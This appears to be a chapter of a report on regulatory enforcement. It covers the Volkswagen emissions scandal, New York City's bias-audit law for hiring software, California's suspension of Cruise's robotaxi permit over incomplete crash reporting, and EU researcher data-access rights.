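In the summer of 2015 the agencies threatened not to certify the 2016 diesels. Volkswagen supervisors in Germany asked for a briefing, which they received on 27 July. On 5 August two employees met a CARB official and again concealed the software. On 18 August supervisors, hoping to get the 2016 cars certified, approved a script for the next day's meeting that would continue the concealment. At the meeting, an employee disobeyed instructions and told CARB that some cars treated their emissions differently on the dynamometer. On 3 September a senior manager formally admitted the defeat device.

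Before the threat, delay had favoured Volkswagen, because a false answer did it almost no harm and might allow months more sales while the regulators checked it. Once the agencies withheld the certificate, Volkswagen could not sell its next model year's diesel cars, and it lost money with every week of delay.

The agencies could also make this threat without proving a violation. To fine Volkswagen, they needed evidence that was hidden in its software, but to withhold a certificate they needed only a measured discrepancy that the company could not explain. In the deterrence condition, the fine *F* had always been huge, but managers thought the chance of detection, *p*, was small enough to risk cheating. A refused certificate would hurt the company even if no one ever found the software.

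By August the company also had few false explanations left. CARB had shown that it would test each supposed repair, so offering another would not delay it for long. Telling the truth would not win the certificate either, but concealment no longer protected the sales that had been the reason for it.

Finally, somebody had to deliver the script in person. The indictment quotes an email from 17 August about keeping one employee away from the meeting "so he would not have to consciously lie". The employee who spoke up two days later may have had reasons unrelated to sales, and we cannot tell from one case whether they would have spoken up without the threat. But the threat led to a meeting at which staff had to either lie to a regulator in person or tell the truth.

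The Audi engines are the best evidence that the power to refuse a certificate was not enough by itself. In January 2015 CARB declined to approve the 2016 cars with 3.0-litre engines until Audi confirmed that they did not share the problem. On 24 March Audi employees falsely assured CARB that they did not, and CARB accepted their word and approved the cars the next day.

After the September admission, CARB tested a 2016 Audi A6 and a 2014 Volkswagen Touareg with a new screening method that went beyond the standard cycles. CARB (2015) told the company this in a letter of 2 November, and the same day the EPA accused Volkswagen of cheating with the larger engines. Volkswagen denied the accusation, but Audi conceded it on 19 November.

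In the final weeks, an in-house lawyer hinted that staff should check their files before an order to preserve them took effect. About 40 employees of Volkswagen and Audi then deleted thousands of documents, many of which Volkswagen later recovered. An authority that plans to rely on a company's documents therefore needs a preservation order before the company knows that it will have to confess.

### Penalties and repairs

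The first notice of violation, on 18 September 2015, covered about 482,000 cars in the United States, which emitted up to 40 times the limit, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. Cars with larger engines, which emitted up to nine times the limit, brought the total to about 590,000. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software, some 8.5 million of them in the European Union. The Congressional Research Service reported that the EPA also refused to certify the 2016 diesels, which halted their sale.

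In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion and civil penalties of $1.5 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. Earlier settlements, mostly to buy back or repair cars and offset the pollution, came to $15.7 billion. The total of $20 billion is about $34,000 for each affected car sold in the United States. Volkswagen had settled an earlier EPA lawsuit, over defeat devices in its 1973 models, for $120,000.

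The plea agreement also required Volkswagen to retain an independent monitor for three years. The company could propose three candidates, but the Department of Justice chose among them and could reject them all. Volkswagen also promised not to employ the monitor for at least two years afterwards, so that the monitor would have less reason to hope for a job there.

Volkswagen took much longer to fix the cars than to confess. CARB rejected a recall plan in January 2016. The agencies approved repairs for various models in 2017 and 2018, and turned down Volkswagen's proposal for manual Passats, according to EPA's *Announcements for Volkswagen Violations*. Most owners of the smaller-engined cars sold them back rather than have them repaired. Volkswagen also had to test its cars on the road with the type of portable instrument that had exposed it.

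### Why Europe had the measurements and did nothing

Most of the affected cars were in Europe, and European officials had been warned. The European Commission's research centre reported in 2011 that diesel cars emitted several times the NOx limit on the road. ICCT (2014) then analysed 97 trips by 15 diesel cars and found that they emitted, on average, about seven times the European limit. Nearly all its European data came from members of the Commission's working group on road testing. European officials had evidence from many more cars than the three that American regulators had to go on.

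The EU, too, had prohibited defeat devices in 2007, with an exception for protecting the engine. But manufacturers did not have to list the devices that adjusted their emission controls until 2016, and national authorities accepted broad claims about engine protection. A car that passed in the laboratory but polluted on the road was legal on paper. A committee of the European Parliament concluded in 2017 that no national authority had searched for defeat devices before the American case. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the engine-protection exception in 2020.

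The approval system gave authorities little reason to search. A manufacturer could apply to any member state, and an approval from one let it sell the car in all of them. The manufacturer also paid the technical service that ran the tests. A strict authority risked losing business to a lenient one, much as a strict auditor did in Gujarat. In countries that made cars, it also risked harming a national industry. The German state of Lower Saxony, for example, owns a fifth of Volkswagen's voting shares. A lenient decision helped protect jobs at home, but the pollution it allowed spread across the continent. Other countries could do little except ask the authority that had granted the approval to act.

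In the United States, if the EPA refused a manufacturer a federal certificate, no other body could issue one. The agency also had a record of acting on measurements. The ICCT's history describes about 30 recall investigations and more than 600 tests a year on cars in use during the 1980s. Manufacturers learned to recall cars voluntarily because the agency could order recalls. Ayres and Braithwaite described this kind of escalating enforcement, and Volkswagen had reason to believe that the EPA could impose its most severe sanction.

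Since September 2020, EU Regulation 2018/858 has required national authorities to test a minimum number of cars already on the market. It also lets the Commission test cars itself, order recalls across the EU, and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per car. This adds a second authority that has no fees to lose when it finds a fault. But manufacturers can still choose which national authority to ask for approval. The new powers also apply mainly after cars go on sale, whereas American regulators can refuse a certificate before any are sold.

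### How far the case is a model

The road tests cost $69,387, which many consumer groups or rival manufacturers could have paid. Suitable equipment and expertise were scarcer. The EPA and universities had developed portable instruments in the 1990s, when the agency was preparing to check emissions from trucks and other heavy vehicles, and a university team with long experience of diesels knew how to use them. Public spending on enforcing the rules for heavy vehicles had therefore produced much of the capacity to test Volkswagen's cars.

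Luck also mattered, because the West Virginia team had planned to drive near its own campus and in north Florida, but moved to southern California, where it could find suitable cars. The move brought in CARB's laboratory, whose clean results made the road results so strange. If the third car had also had high emissions on the road, people would naturally have concluded that diesels polluted heavily in real driving, which European officials already believed and tolerated.

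When the same university later tested two Fiat Chrysler diesels, the company objected that a law firm suing it seemed to have commissioned the work and that the university would not discuss its methods, Automotive Testing Technology International reported. A law firm has as much interest in a high reading as a factory in Gujarat had in a low one, so the objection deserved an answer, ideally a repeat measurement by someone else. It did not show the readings were wrong, and Fiat Chrysler's American subsidiary pleaded guilty in 2022 to conspiracy over its diesels' emissions.

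Regulators have since made the test harder to recognise. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the agency announced a week after its first notice that it would add screening for defeat devices to its checks. Carder and colleagues suggested going further, with surprise driving cycles or cycles that regulators change from time to time. In Europe, new models have had to pass a test on public roads since September 2017. At first they could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit, and later up to about 1.5 times.

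Roadside measurements in European cities show that diesels approved under these rules emit much less NOx than those sold just before them. The scandal does not fully explain the improvement, because the Commission's working group was already preparing road tests when it broke. The scandal probably helped to get the tests adopted, and it damaged the market for diesels, whose share of new cars in the EU fell from about half in 2015 to little more than a tenth in 2024. Many of the older cars are still on the road, and new approval rules do not reduce their emissions.

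## New York City's law on audits of hiring software

New York City requires much less of employers who sort job applicants with software than the EPA requires of carmakers. An employer may use such software if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results, whatever they were. The city council passed this rule, Local Law 144, in 2021, and the city began to enforce it in July 2023. It was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

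Unlike the EPA, the law relies on publicity rather than approval. In theory, applicants would avoid employers with biased software, and employers would press their suppliers for fairer software. That could work only if people could find the audits, but researchers who looked for them found very few.

### Which software the law covers

The law applies to "automated employment decision tools". These are programs that use machine learning or similar methods to score, classify or recommend people, where an employer uses the result to "substantially assist or replace" its own judgement in hiring or promotion. Screening counts as a decision, so the law can cover a program that only chooses whom to interview. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law does not cover a program that searches a bank of résumés for people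 to invite to apply, because those people have not yet applied.

The department that enforces the law defined "substantially assist" in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two firms use the same résumé-scoring program to assess the same applicants. The first weights the score at 40% and an interview and a work sample at 30% each, so it needs an audit. The second weights the score at 30% and the other two at 35% each, so it does not.

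An employer that uses a covered tool must post the audit summary, including the figures for each group of applicants, in the jobs section of its website. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will do so and what qualities the tool assesses. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, but the rule does not require the employer to offer one.

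The auditor may not work for the employer or the vendor, hold a financial interest in either, or have helped to build or sell the tool. Nobody licenses the auditors, and the client can choose and pay them, as factories did in Gujarat before the experiment. If an audit finds that the software strongly favours one group, the law requires no action beyond posting the figures, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

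The penalties are small for a large company. Under the text in AGORA's *NYC Local Law 144*, a first violation costs up to $500 and each later one between $500 and $1,500. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, so a year of daily violations at the top rate would cost $547,500.

### Working out an impact ratio

The audit's main figure is the impact ratio, which is the rate at which the tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. In the department's own example, the software put forward 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants, the most successful group:

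170 ÷ 390 = 43.6%

412 ÷ 797 = 51.7%

43.6 ÷ 51.7 = 0.84

American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 uses the same calculation but sets no minimum ratio.

Auditors also have to report combinations of sex and race, which can be very small groups. The example includes 17 Native American women, of whom the software selected seven. Their ratio, measured against white men, is 0.79, but it would have been 0.90 if the software had selected one more of them. The rule therefore lets auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as they report its size and selection rate. This avoids some misleading numbers, but it also removes the smallest groups, often Indigenous ones, from the comparison.

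Many tools give scores and leave the cut-off to the employer. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the audit reports a perfect ratio of 1.0. If the employer then interviews only the top 20, made up of 16 men and four women, women get interviews at a quarter of the men's rate, and the audit does not show it. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, list this mismatch between the required figures and how employers use scores as one of the law's main weaknesses.

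### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In the autumn of 2023, 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers, spending up to half an hour on each employer and searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that they found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants among 391 employers. Of the 267 employers with openings in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. Only 11 employers in the whole sample had posted both.

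The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers sent by email. The sample also leaned towards companies that hire Cornell graduates. But the search was more thorough than most applicants would attempt, and the researchers found only two more audits when they wrote to the employers afterwards.

None of this proved that anyone had broken the law. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such software, might give the score slightly too little weight for the law to apply, might still be looking for an auditor, or might have posted the audit where the students missed it. It might also be breaking the law. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, because the employer decides whether its tool is covered and does not have to tell anyone how it decided. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can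 count the employers that comply but not those that violate the law. Of the 26 employers that answered their survey, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

Unlike the EPA in the Volkswagen case, New York had no suspicious measurement to act on, and employers did not have to explain why they had posted no audit results. Enforcement started with complaints, and the department asked complainants for the name and type of the tool. An applicant who was not notified that a tool was used will seldom know either.

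The probability of detection in the deterrence condition was close to zero. If the city fined one offender in a hundred the maximum penalty, the expected cost of breaking the law would be only about $5,500 a year. An employer with a poor impact ratio also had a good reason not to publish it, since federal regulators or rejected applicants could use it as evidence in a discrimination case. According to Wright and colleagues, several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Another employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the study began, though outsiders don't know why.

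### What the auditors ran into

*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) is based on interviews, held between July and December 2023, with 16 people who worked as auditors or in related roles under the law. Most liked the law's aims but thought it worked badly. Those who had followed the drafting blamed lobbying by vendors and large employers for the narrow definition of a covered tool. In public comments on the draft rule, civil society groups had often asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" test because employers could use it to exempt themselves, while industry had asked to keep it.

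Even willing employers often lacked the data, because the software belonged to a vendor that the law did not bind. One auditor described having to be aggressive with a vendor to get the records, and others ran into non-disclosure agreements. Some clients had never recorded applicants' race or sex and concluded that their software could not be biased. One client assumed that half its applicants were women because about half the population is, although the department forbids guessed data.

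The auditors disagreed about what independence required. Some sold advice along with the audit, a practice American law restricts for financial auditors. Others thought that selling advice disqualified a firm from calling itself an auditor. A few employers had their audits done in-house, reasoning that another department was independent enough. One auditor pointed out that it would be easy to choose the rows of data that gave a client excellent results.

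The interviews explain how an audit could satisfy the department's rule and still reveal little. Sixteen interviews cannot establish how common any of this was, and not every known auditor agreed to take part. Some interviewees also described benefits, such as clients who began discussing how they used AI.

### What the posted audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, which took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central list. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had posted an audit.

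Some of the posted audits complied with the law only on paper. When an employer has too little real data, the rule lets the auditor use test data without specifying its source. One audit used applicant scores generated by a random-number function. Such scores are the same on average for every group, so the audit did not test the hiring software. Another used test data in which every group had the same selection rate. An employer that posted either kind of report could still tell applicants that an independent auditor had examined its software.

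Missing information weakened many of the other audits. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues estimated how much this could matter by supposing that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group. The department's example has 250 such applicants. If all of them were Black and the software had rejected them all, it would have selected 170 of 640 Black applicants, and the ratio would fall from 0.84 to 0.51. If the software had selected all 250, the ratio would be 1.27. Under this assumption, which nobody expects to hold, 70% of the ratios the researchers could test might fall below 0.8. If the unknown applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, 28% might.

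Many employers evidently published unflattering numbers. In the larger collection, 53% of audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues found only nine such ratios among 386, and they suspected that employers were holding back bad results. The two figures are not directly comparable, because one low ratio is enough to put an audit in the 53% and an audit can contain many ratios. The department's example has 23. A non-white group was behind a white one in only 41% of the low results.

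According to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024), some employers stopped using the tools altogether even though the city was not enforcing the law. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. We cannot tell whether this helped applicants, because their applications presumably went to human reviewers, who may be more or less biased than the tools. The law does not require audits of human reviewers.

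### One problem found by the city, 17 by the state

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported on the city's first two years of enforcing the law and judged the enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. City staff had reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and identified one instance of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential instances.

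The state's figure counts potential problems, some of which might not have held up at a hearing, but the gap is too wide to be explained by a few borderline cases. City staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. When the state's auditors called 311, the city's general number, with test complaints about hiring software, 75% of the calls never reached the department.

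A legal limit on what the city could see therefore explains only part of the failure. State auditors found problems the city had missed in the publicly posted audits. But closer reading could only catch employers that had posted something, and the city's narrow review did not cover companies that had not.

### What the city has done since

The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask them to demonstrate their tools. The interviews and demonstrations could matter most, since an official who asks how a company weighs a score can test its claim to be exempt. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, told employers to prepare for stronger enforcement. Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells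 the audits that the law requires and produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.

The department has also become more aggressive. Sam Levine, formerly head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over as commissioner in early 2026. In September he announced a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases, and the city reached a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash over workers' pay. In October the department proposed a rule that would stop companies from escaping liability under consumer law by blaming their technology.

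Little of this concerns hiring software directly. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to companies about the department's new approach, mentions Local Law 144 as an example of the department's interest in algorithms. It names no case under the law, though one would have been relevant to the warning. The POWER Act, a bill announced in October, would let workers and others sue over unlawful business practices, according to Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026). Depending on its final wording, it might let applicants sue employers without waiting for the department.

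### An audit that nobody ordered

Five years before New York's law took effect, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that publicity could change commercial software. In *Gender Shades* (2018), they tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, maker of Face++, that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. They used 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, chosen to balance men and women and lighter and darker skin. No law required the test, and the companies had not commissioned it.

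The programs were wrong about at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Error for darker-skinned women, 2018 study | Error for darker-skinned women, 2019 study |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | 34.5% | 4.1% |
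| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |

All three companies named in the 2018 audit released new versions within seven months. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos suggests that being named mattered, but the evidence is limited because nobody had measured those two earlier, and they may have been improving too. The named companies may also have already been working on updates before the audit. Since the researchers reused the same photographs, the gains could partly reflect tuning to a known test.

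### Why publicity worked for face analysis

Buolamwini and Gebru held the results, so the companies could not withhold bad ones. In New York the employer holds them, and the worse they are, the more it has to lose by posting them. The researchers also needed only the service that any customer could buy from the companies, and they ran the same pictures through every program, so a buyer could easily see which one did worst.

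New York's audits don't allow such a ranking because each uses its own mix of data, often pooled from several employers. Gerchick and colleagues found reports posted by JetBlue, Pfizer and other companies that seemed to repeat results from the same analyses of tools from the vendor HireVue. An applicant who reads JetBlue's report may therefore learn very little about hiring at JetBlue.

The embarrassed companies could also do something about the problem. Microsoft could retrain its own program and risked losing customers to rivals. An employer in New York usually rents its hiring software and can only ask the vendor for a better version or stop using it. Applicants have less leverage than corporate customers, because few people can turn down a job over an impact ratio, even if they find and understand it.

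Outsiders could try an audit like *Gender Shades* on hiring software by sending employers matched, fictitious applications, as economists have long done to detect discrimination by people. But the replies would reflect the whole hiring process, including human reviewers, not just the software.

The studies of Local Law 144 recommend changes that would bring it closer to the conditions under which publicity worked. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to file their audits in a standard format with the department that enforces the law, for a public archive that keeps old versions. Groves and colleagues want duties on vendors as well as employers. That is hard for a city because most vendors are based elsewhere, whereas state laws that require audits of frontier AI can bind the developer itself. Wright and colleagues want the law to cover any system that turns applicants' data into a simple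 score or ranking, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. The city may not need a new law for that, because the department wrote the weighting test into its own rule.

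## Cruise in San Francisco: a reporting failure and a suspended permit

Unlike New York City, which could do little to employers beyond small fines, California can take a driverless car company off the road in a day, because the company needs a state permit to operate. In October 2023 the state suspended the permit of Cruise, a robotaxi company about 79% owned by General Motors (GM), three weeks after a Cruise car dragged a woman along a San Francisco street. The state's reasons were that the car had behaved dangerously and that Cruise had not told the regulator about it.

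### Three regulators and a city

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides which companies may test driverless cars and which may offer them to the public. It can suspend a permit immediately, for instance if it judges the cars unsafe or finds that the company misrepresented safety information. The company can ask for a hearing, but the suspension applies in the meantime.

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) licenses the same companies to carry passengers. That licence depends on the DMV's permit, so a DMV suspension stops the taxi service too. The CPUC itself can also suspend a licence or impose a fine.

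The federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates defects and can order recalls, but it does not approve cars before they go on the road. Under a standing order from 2021, companies must report certain crashes involving automated driving within a day, update the report on the tenth day, and update it again the following month if they learn anything important. Each report must describe what happened before, during and after the crash.

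San Francisco's city government had none of these powers. It had asked the CPUC to let robotaxis expand only in steps, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney applauds DMV decision* (2023). Instead, robotaxi companies got full access to the city in August 2023, according to Automotive Fleet's *DMV Suspends Cruise Deployment in San Francisco* (2023). After a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet, InsideEVs reported.

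### What each authority learned

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October, the driver of a Nissan hit a woman on a crossing and fled. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless Cruise car, which braked hard, ran over her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the impact as a side collision. The car was programmed to pull out of traffic after a side collision, so it moved off again, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

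The fullest account of the next day is a review that Cruise (2024) filed with the CPUC. Cruise and GM commissioned it from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors. By 3:45 a.m. an engineer had concluded from the car's data that it had probably dragged the woman, and he posted this in a chat channel with 77 members. More than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. meeting where the dragging was discussed. By 6:28 a.m. staff had a 45-second video of the dragging.

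Cruise briefed the authorities one after another that day, and they came away knowing different things.

| Authority | What Cruise gave it on 3 October | When it got the rest |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | A video call in which the footage cut out before the dragging, then the full video, then a written report that omitted the dragging | In writing on 3 November |
| DMV | A meeting at which, by the DMV's account, the video ended when the car first stopped | Full video on 13 October, after the DMV asked for it |
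| CPUC | A phone call that did not mention the dragging | Full video on 19 October, after the CPUC asked for it |
| City transport, police and fire officials | The full video, several times | The same day |

The California DMV gave its account of the meeting in its *Order of Suspension* (2023). Most of the Cruise staff who attended remembered playing the whole video, with interruptions from a bad internet connection, and a search of the presenter's computer did not settle whether they had. Quinn Emanuel considered the dispute irrelevant because nobody from Cruise had told the DMV in words that the car had dragged the woman.

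Accounts of the phone call to the CPUC conflict in a similar way. A Cruise employee recalled offering to show the video, but the CPUC's analyst swore that the employee had not. Two days later the CPUC formally requested information, including video. Cruise replied on the last day allowed. Its written answers mentioned that the car had pulled over but not that the woman was underneath it. According to the CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023), Cruise went 15 days without giving a full account.

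The city officials, who saw the video play properly, noticed the second movement at once and asked for replays. The DMV later learned of it from another government agency, which it did not name in its order. The overlap between regulators, which companies often complain about, exposed the omission in this case.

Cruise gave journalists less information than it gave any authority. It showed them a clip that ended at the point of impact and told them that the car had come to a complete stop immediately afterwards. It kept saying this for hours after its leaders knew it was false. *Forbes* reported the dragging on 6 October, citing a San Francisco politician.

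### Why Cruise left it out

Early headlines had blamed Cruise for the whole accident, and according to Cruise's review, its executives became fixated on correcting them. Staff planned to play the video for regulators and wait for questions. According to notes from a preparatory meeting, a company lawyer considered the second movement the "biggest issue", but nobody raised it when the video failed. Some of the people who briefed officials had not seen the full video.

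Cruise had left its federal crash reports mainly to a paralegal, who did not know about the dragging when he filed the first one. Before filing the second, he asked colleagues whether they had any news about the incident, particularly about the pedestrian. One replied "Unfortunately no", meaning only that he had no news of her condition. The paralegal then told NHTSA that there were no updates, and no lawyer checked the report.

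Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. Cruise had sent the full video to NHTSA and shown it to the city on the same day, which makes an attempt to hide it from the DMV less likely. But employees said they had heard that a colleague was relieved the DMV had not noticed, and one recalled words to the effect of "we dodged a bullet".

Cruise and GM paid for the review, and the reviewers did not interview any regulators. The review is more reliable on what employees wrote to each other that night, much of which embarrassed the company, than on their motives. In November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation (the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). The charge concerned the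 written report rather than the briefings, and a company may admit a charge to avoid a trial, but the admission still makes it hard to treat the review's finding on intent as conclusive.

The CPUC did not have to determine whether Cruise intended to mislead it, because its rule against misleading the commission also covers unintentional omissions of essential facts. Under such a rule, a regulator does not have to reconstruct what dozens of employees were thinking.

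### The fines and the permit

| Date | Consequence | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | DMV suspends Cruise's driverless permits | All driverless service in California, with no end date |
| 2 November 2023 | Cruise files a recall with NHTSA | 950 vehicles |
| 20 June 2024 | CPUC accepts a settlement | $112,500 |
| 26 September 2024 | NHTSA and Cruise sign a consent order | $1.5 million and at least two years of extra reporting |
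| November 2024 | Cruise agrees to a deferred prosecution | $500,000 and three years of conditions |
| December 2024 | GM stops funding Cruise's robotaxis | More than $10 billion spent since 2016 |

The three penalties come to about $2.1 million, or 0.02% of what GM had spent on Cruise. The CPUC fined Cruise $7,500 for each of the 15 days, which Claims Journal (2024) described as the maximum. Fortune (2024) had reported a possible fine of $1.5 million, which matches 15 days at the $100,000 daily maximum in another part of the same code. Cruise also paid the injured woman $8 million, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian-Dragging Incident* (2024), nearly four times the penalties combined.

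The order of events is the best evidence that the permit mattered more than the fines. On 3 October Cruise's engineers and safety staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix, and the chief executive and chief operating officer decided against it. When NHTSA said on 12 October that it would open an investigation, Cruise's staff prepared to object that such investigations were "punitive" and bad for the company's reputation, and the cars kept running. The DMV suspended the permits on 24 October, and by 27 October Cruise had paused driverless service in every city, including those in Arizona and Texas, where the DMV has no authority. The written report that finally described the dragging, which GM had urged Cruise to include, followed a week later.

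By mid-December the chief executive had resigned and Cruise had fired nine other executives and cut 24% of its staff, according to Fox Business' *GM's robotaxi unit Cruise offers money to settle California crash probe*. No authority had yet fined the company.

The suspension alone probably does not explain GM's withdrawal. GM blamed growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business, and Cruise had been expensive long before the crash. But Cruise lost more than a year to the suspension, while its main rival, Alphabet's Waymo, kept carrying passengers under the same rules.

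Unlike the suspension alone, the recall required Cruise to describe the defect publicly and commit to a software update that would have kept the car still on 2 October. Cruise promised to install the update before resuming driverless service. The DMV would not reinstate the permits until Cruise had shown that it had corrected the problems. The cars could earn nothing without a permit, so the suspension removed the reason to delay the fix.

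In the deterrence condition, losing a permit acts as a very large *F*, much like the American agencies' withholding of Volkswagen's certificate. The DMV did not have to prove that Cruise had lied on purpose, or that its car had caused the original accident. The weakness of this power is its severity, because a regulator will hesitate to shut down a whole service over a minor lapse. The DMV took no intermediate step between asking Cruise to halve its fleet and shutting down the service.

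### Evidence in the operator's hands

The outsiders depended on Cruise for nearly everything they knew. Police at the scene let the company take the car instead of impounding it, in exchange for a 14-second clip that did not show the dragging. When the DMV asked for a longer video, Cruise put one together from six cameras but left out the lower front views, which showed the collision best. The DMV rejected it and demanded the original. Frontier AI developers likewise hold the logs when something goes wrong with a model.

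The DMV had the strongest power but the weakest right to a report. Cruise read the state's rules as requiring a written description of a collision only when the car was on a testing permit. This car was on a deployment permit, so the company sent the DMV only an insurance form. On that reading, the state was entitled to know more about cars still being tested than about cars already serving the public. The CPUC had the same gap, because its condition was that companies send it copies of whatever reports the DMV required.

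Regulators also missed some incidents. NHTSA investigated four encounters between Cruise cars and pedestrians, and it had learned of two of them only through social media.

No authority commissioned an independent account of the disclosures. SFist reported that San Francisco asked the CPUC for one, but the commission relied on the review Cruise paid for. The city opposed the proposed settlement and wanted the CPUC to gather more information first.

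### California's rules in 2026

On 28 April 2026 the California DMV adopted new rules for driverless vehicles, which a California Assembly (2026) hearing paper described as the most significant update since 2018. The rules require companies to report more about collisions and disclose how many miles their vehicles drive (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Without mileage, a regulator cannot tell whether a fleet with more crashes is more dangerous or just drives more.

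Companies must also report hard braking and vehicles that get stuck, according to Speedway Media's *Who Gets a Ticket When a Driverless Car Is Pulled Over?* (2026). Since July, police have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to give the DMV the details, or 24 hours in serious cases. In the article, Phil Koopman, an engineer who studies autonomous vehicle safety, expects small fines to have little effect on a large company but thinks a record of violations would let the DMV act on patterns.

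Reporting duties have therefore grown, but the wider collision reports must cover robotaxis on deployment permits to close the gap that Cruise found. The CPUC's separate requirements for robotaxis have not changed, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

The DMV can now also limit a company's fleet size, locations and speed, or the weather in which its cars may drive, without suspending the permit. In November 2026 it barred Waymo from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*), after Waymo's cars had driven through construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). In 2023 the DMV had only asked Cruise to reduce its fleet, but it could order Waymo off the freeways without closing the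 rest of the service.

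## X and researchers' right to data under EU law

Anyone could rent a Volkswagen and measure its exhaust, but a researcher who wants to know what a social network shows its users, and to whom, needs records that only the company holds. California's regulators were in a similar position when they needed Cruise's video. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022, gives researchers a legal right to some of those records. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections and minors, and Article 40 lets outsiders study the same risks.

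The main test of this right has been X, the social network that Elon Musk bought in 2022, when it was still called Twitter.

### Two routes to the data

Article 40(12) covers public data, such as posts, likes and shares. Researchers apply to the company, which decides whether to grant access. Applicants need not work at a university, but they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to protect the data.

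Article 40(4) lets researchers request documentary access to a company's internal data, such as records of what individual users saw, changes to moderation systems, or the results of tests the company ran before releasing a feature. Only people affiliated with a research organisation can apply. The regulator in the country where the company has its EU base vets the researchers and, if it approves them, requires the company to give them access. For most large platforms, that regulator is Ireland's media commission, Coimisiún na Meán.

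### Applying for internal data

The second route opened on 28 October 2025, after *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) set out the procedure. Researchers start with a catalogue of internal data that each company must publish. The catalogue need not be complete, and researchers may request data that it leaves out. They have to specify data they have never seen, a problem that Bertaglia, Annabell and colleagues consider inherent in the system in *The Great Data Standoff*.

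Applicants must prove each researcher's affiliation and independence, justify the data and the period requested, explain how they will keep the data safe, and promise to publish their results free of charge. The regulator then has 80 working days, about four months, to refuse with reasons or send the company a "reasoned request" that sets a date and the conditions of access. The regulator can require researchers to work in a secure computing environment that the data never leaves.

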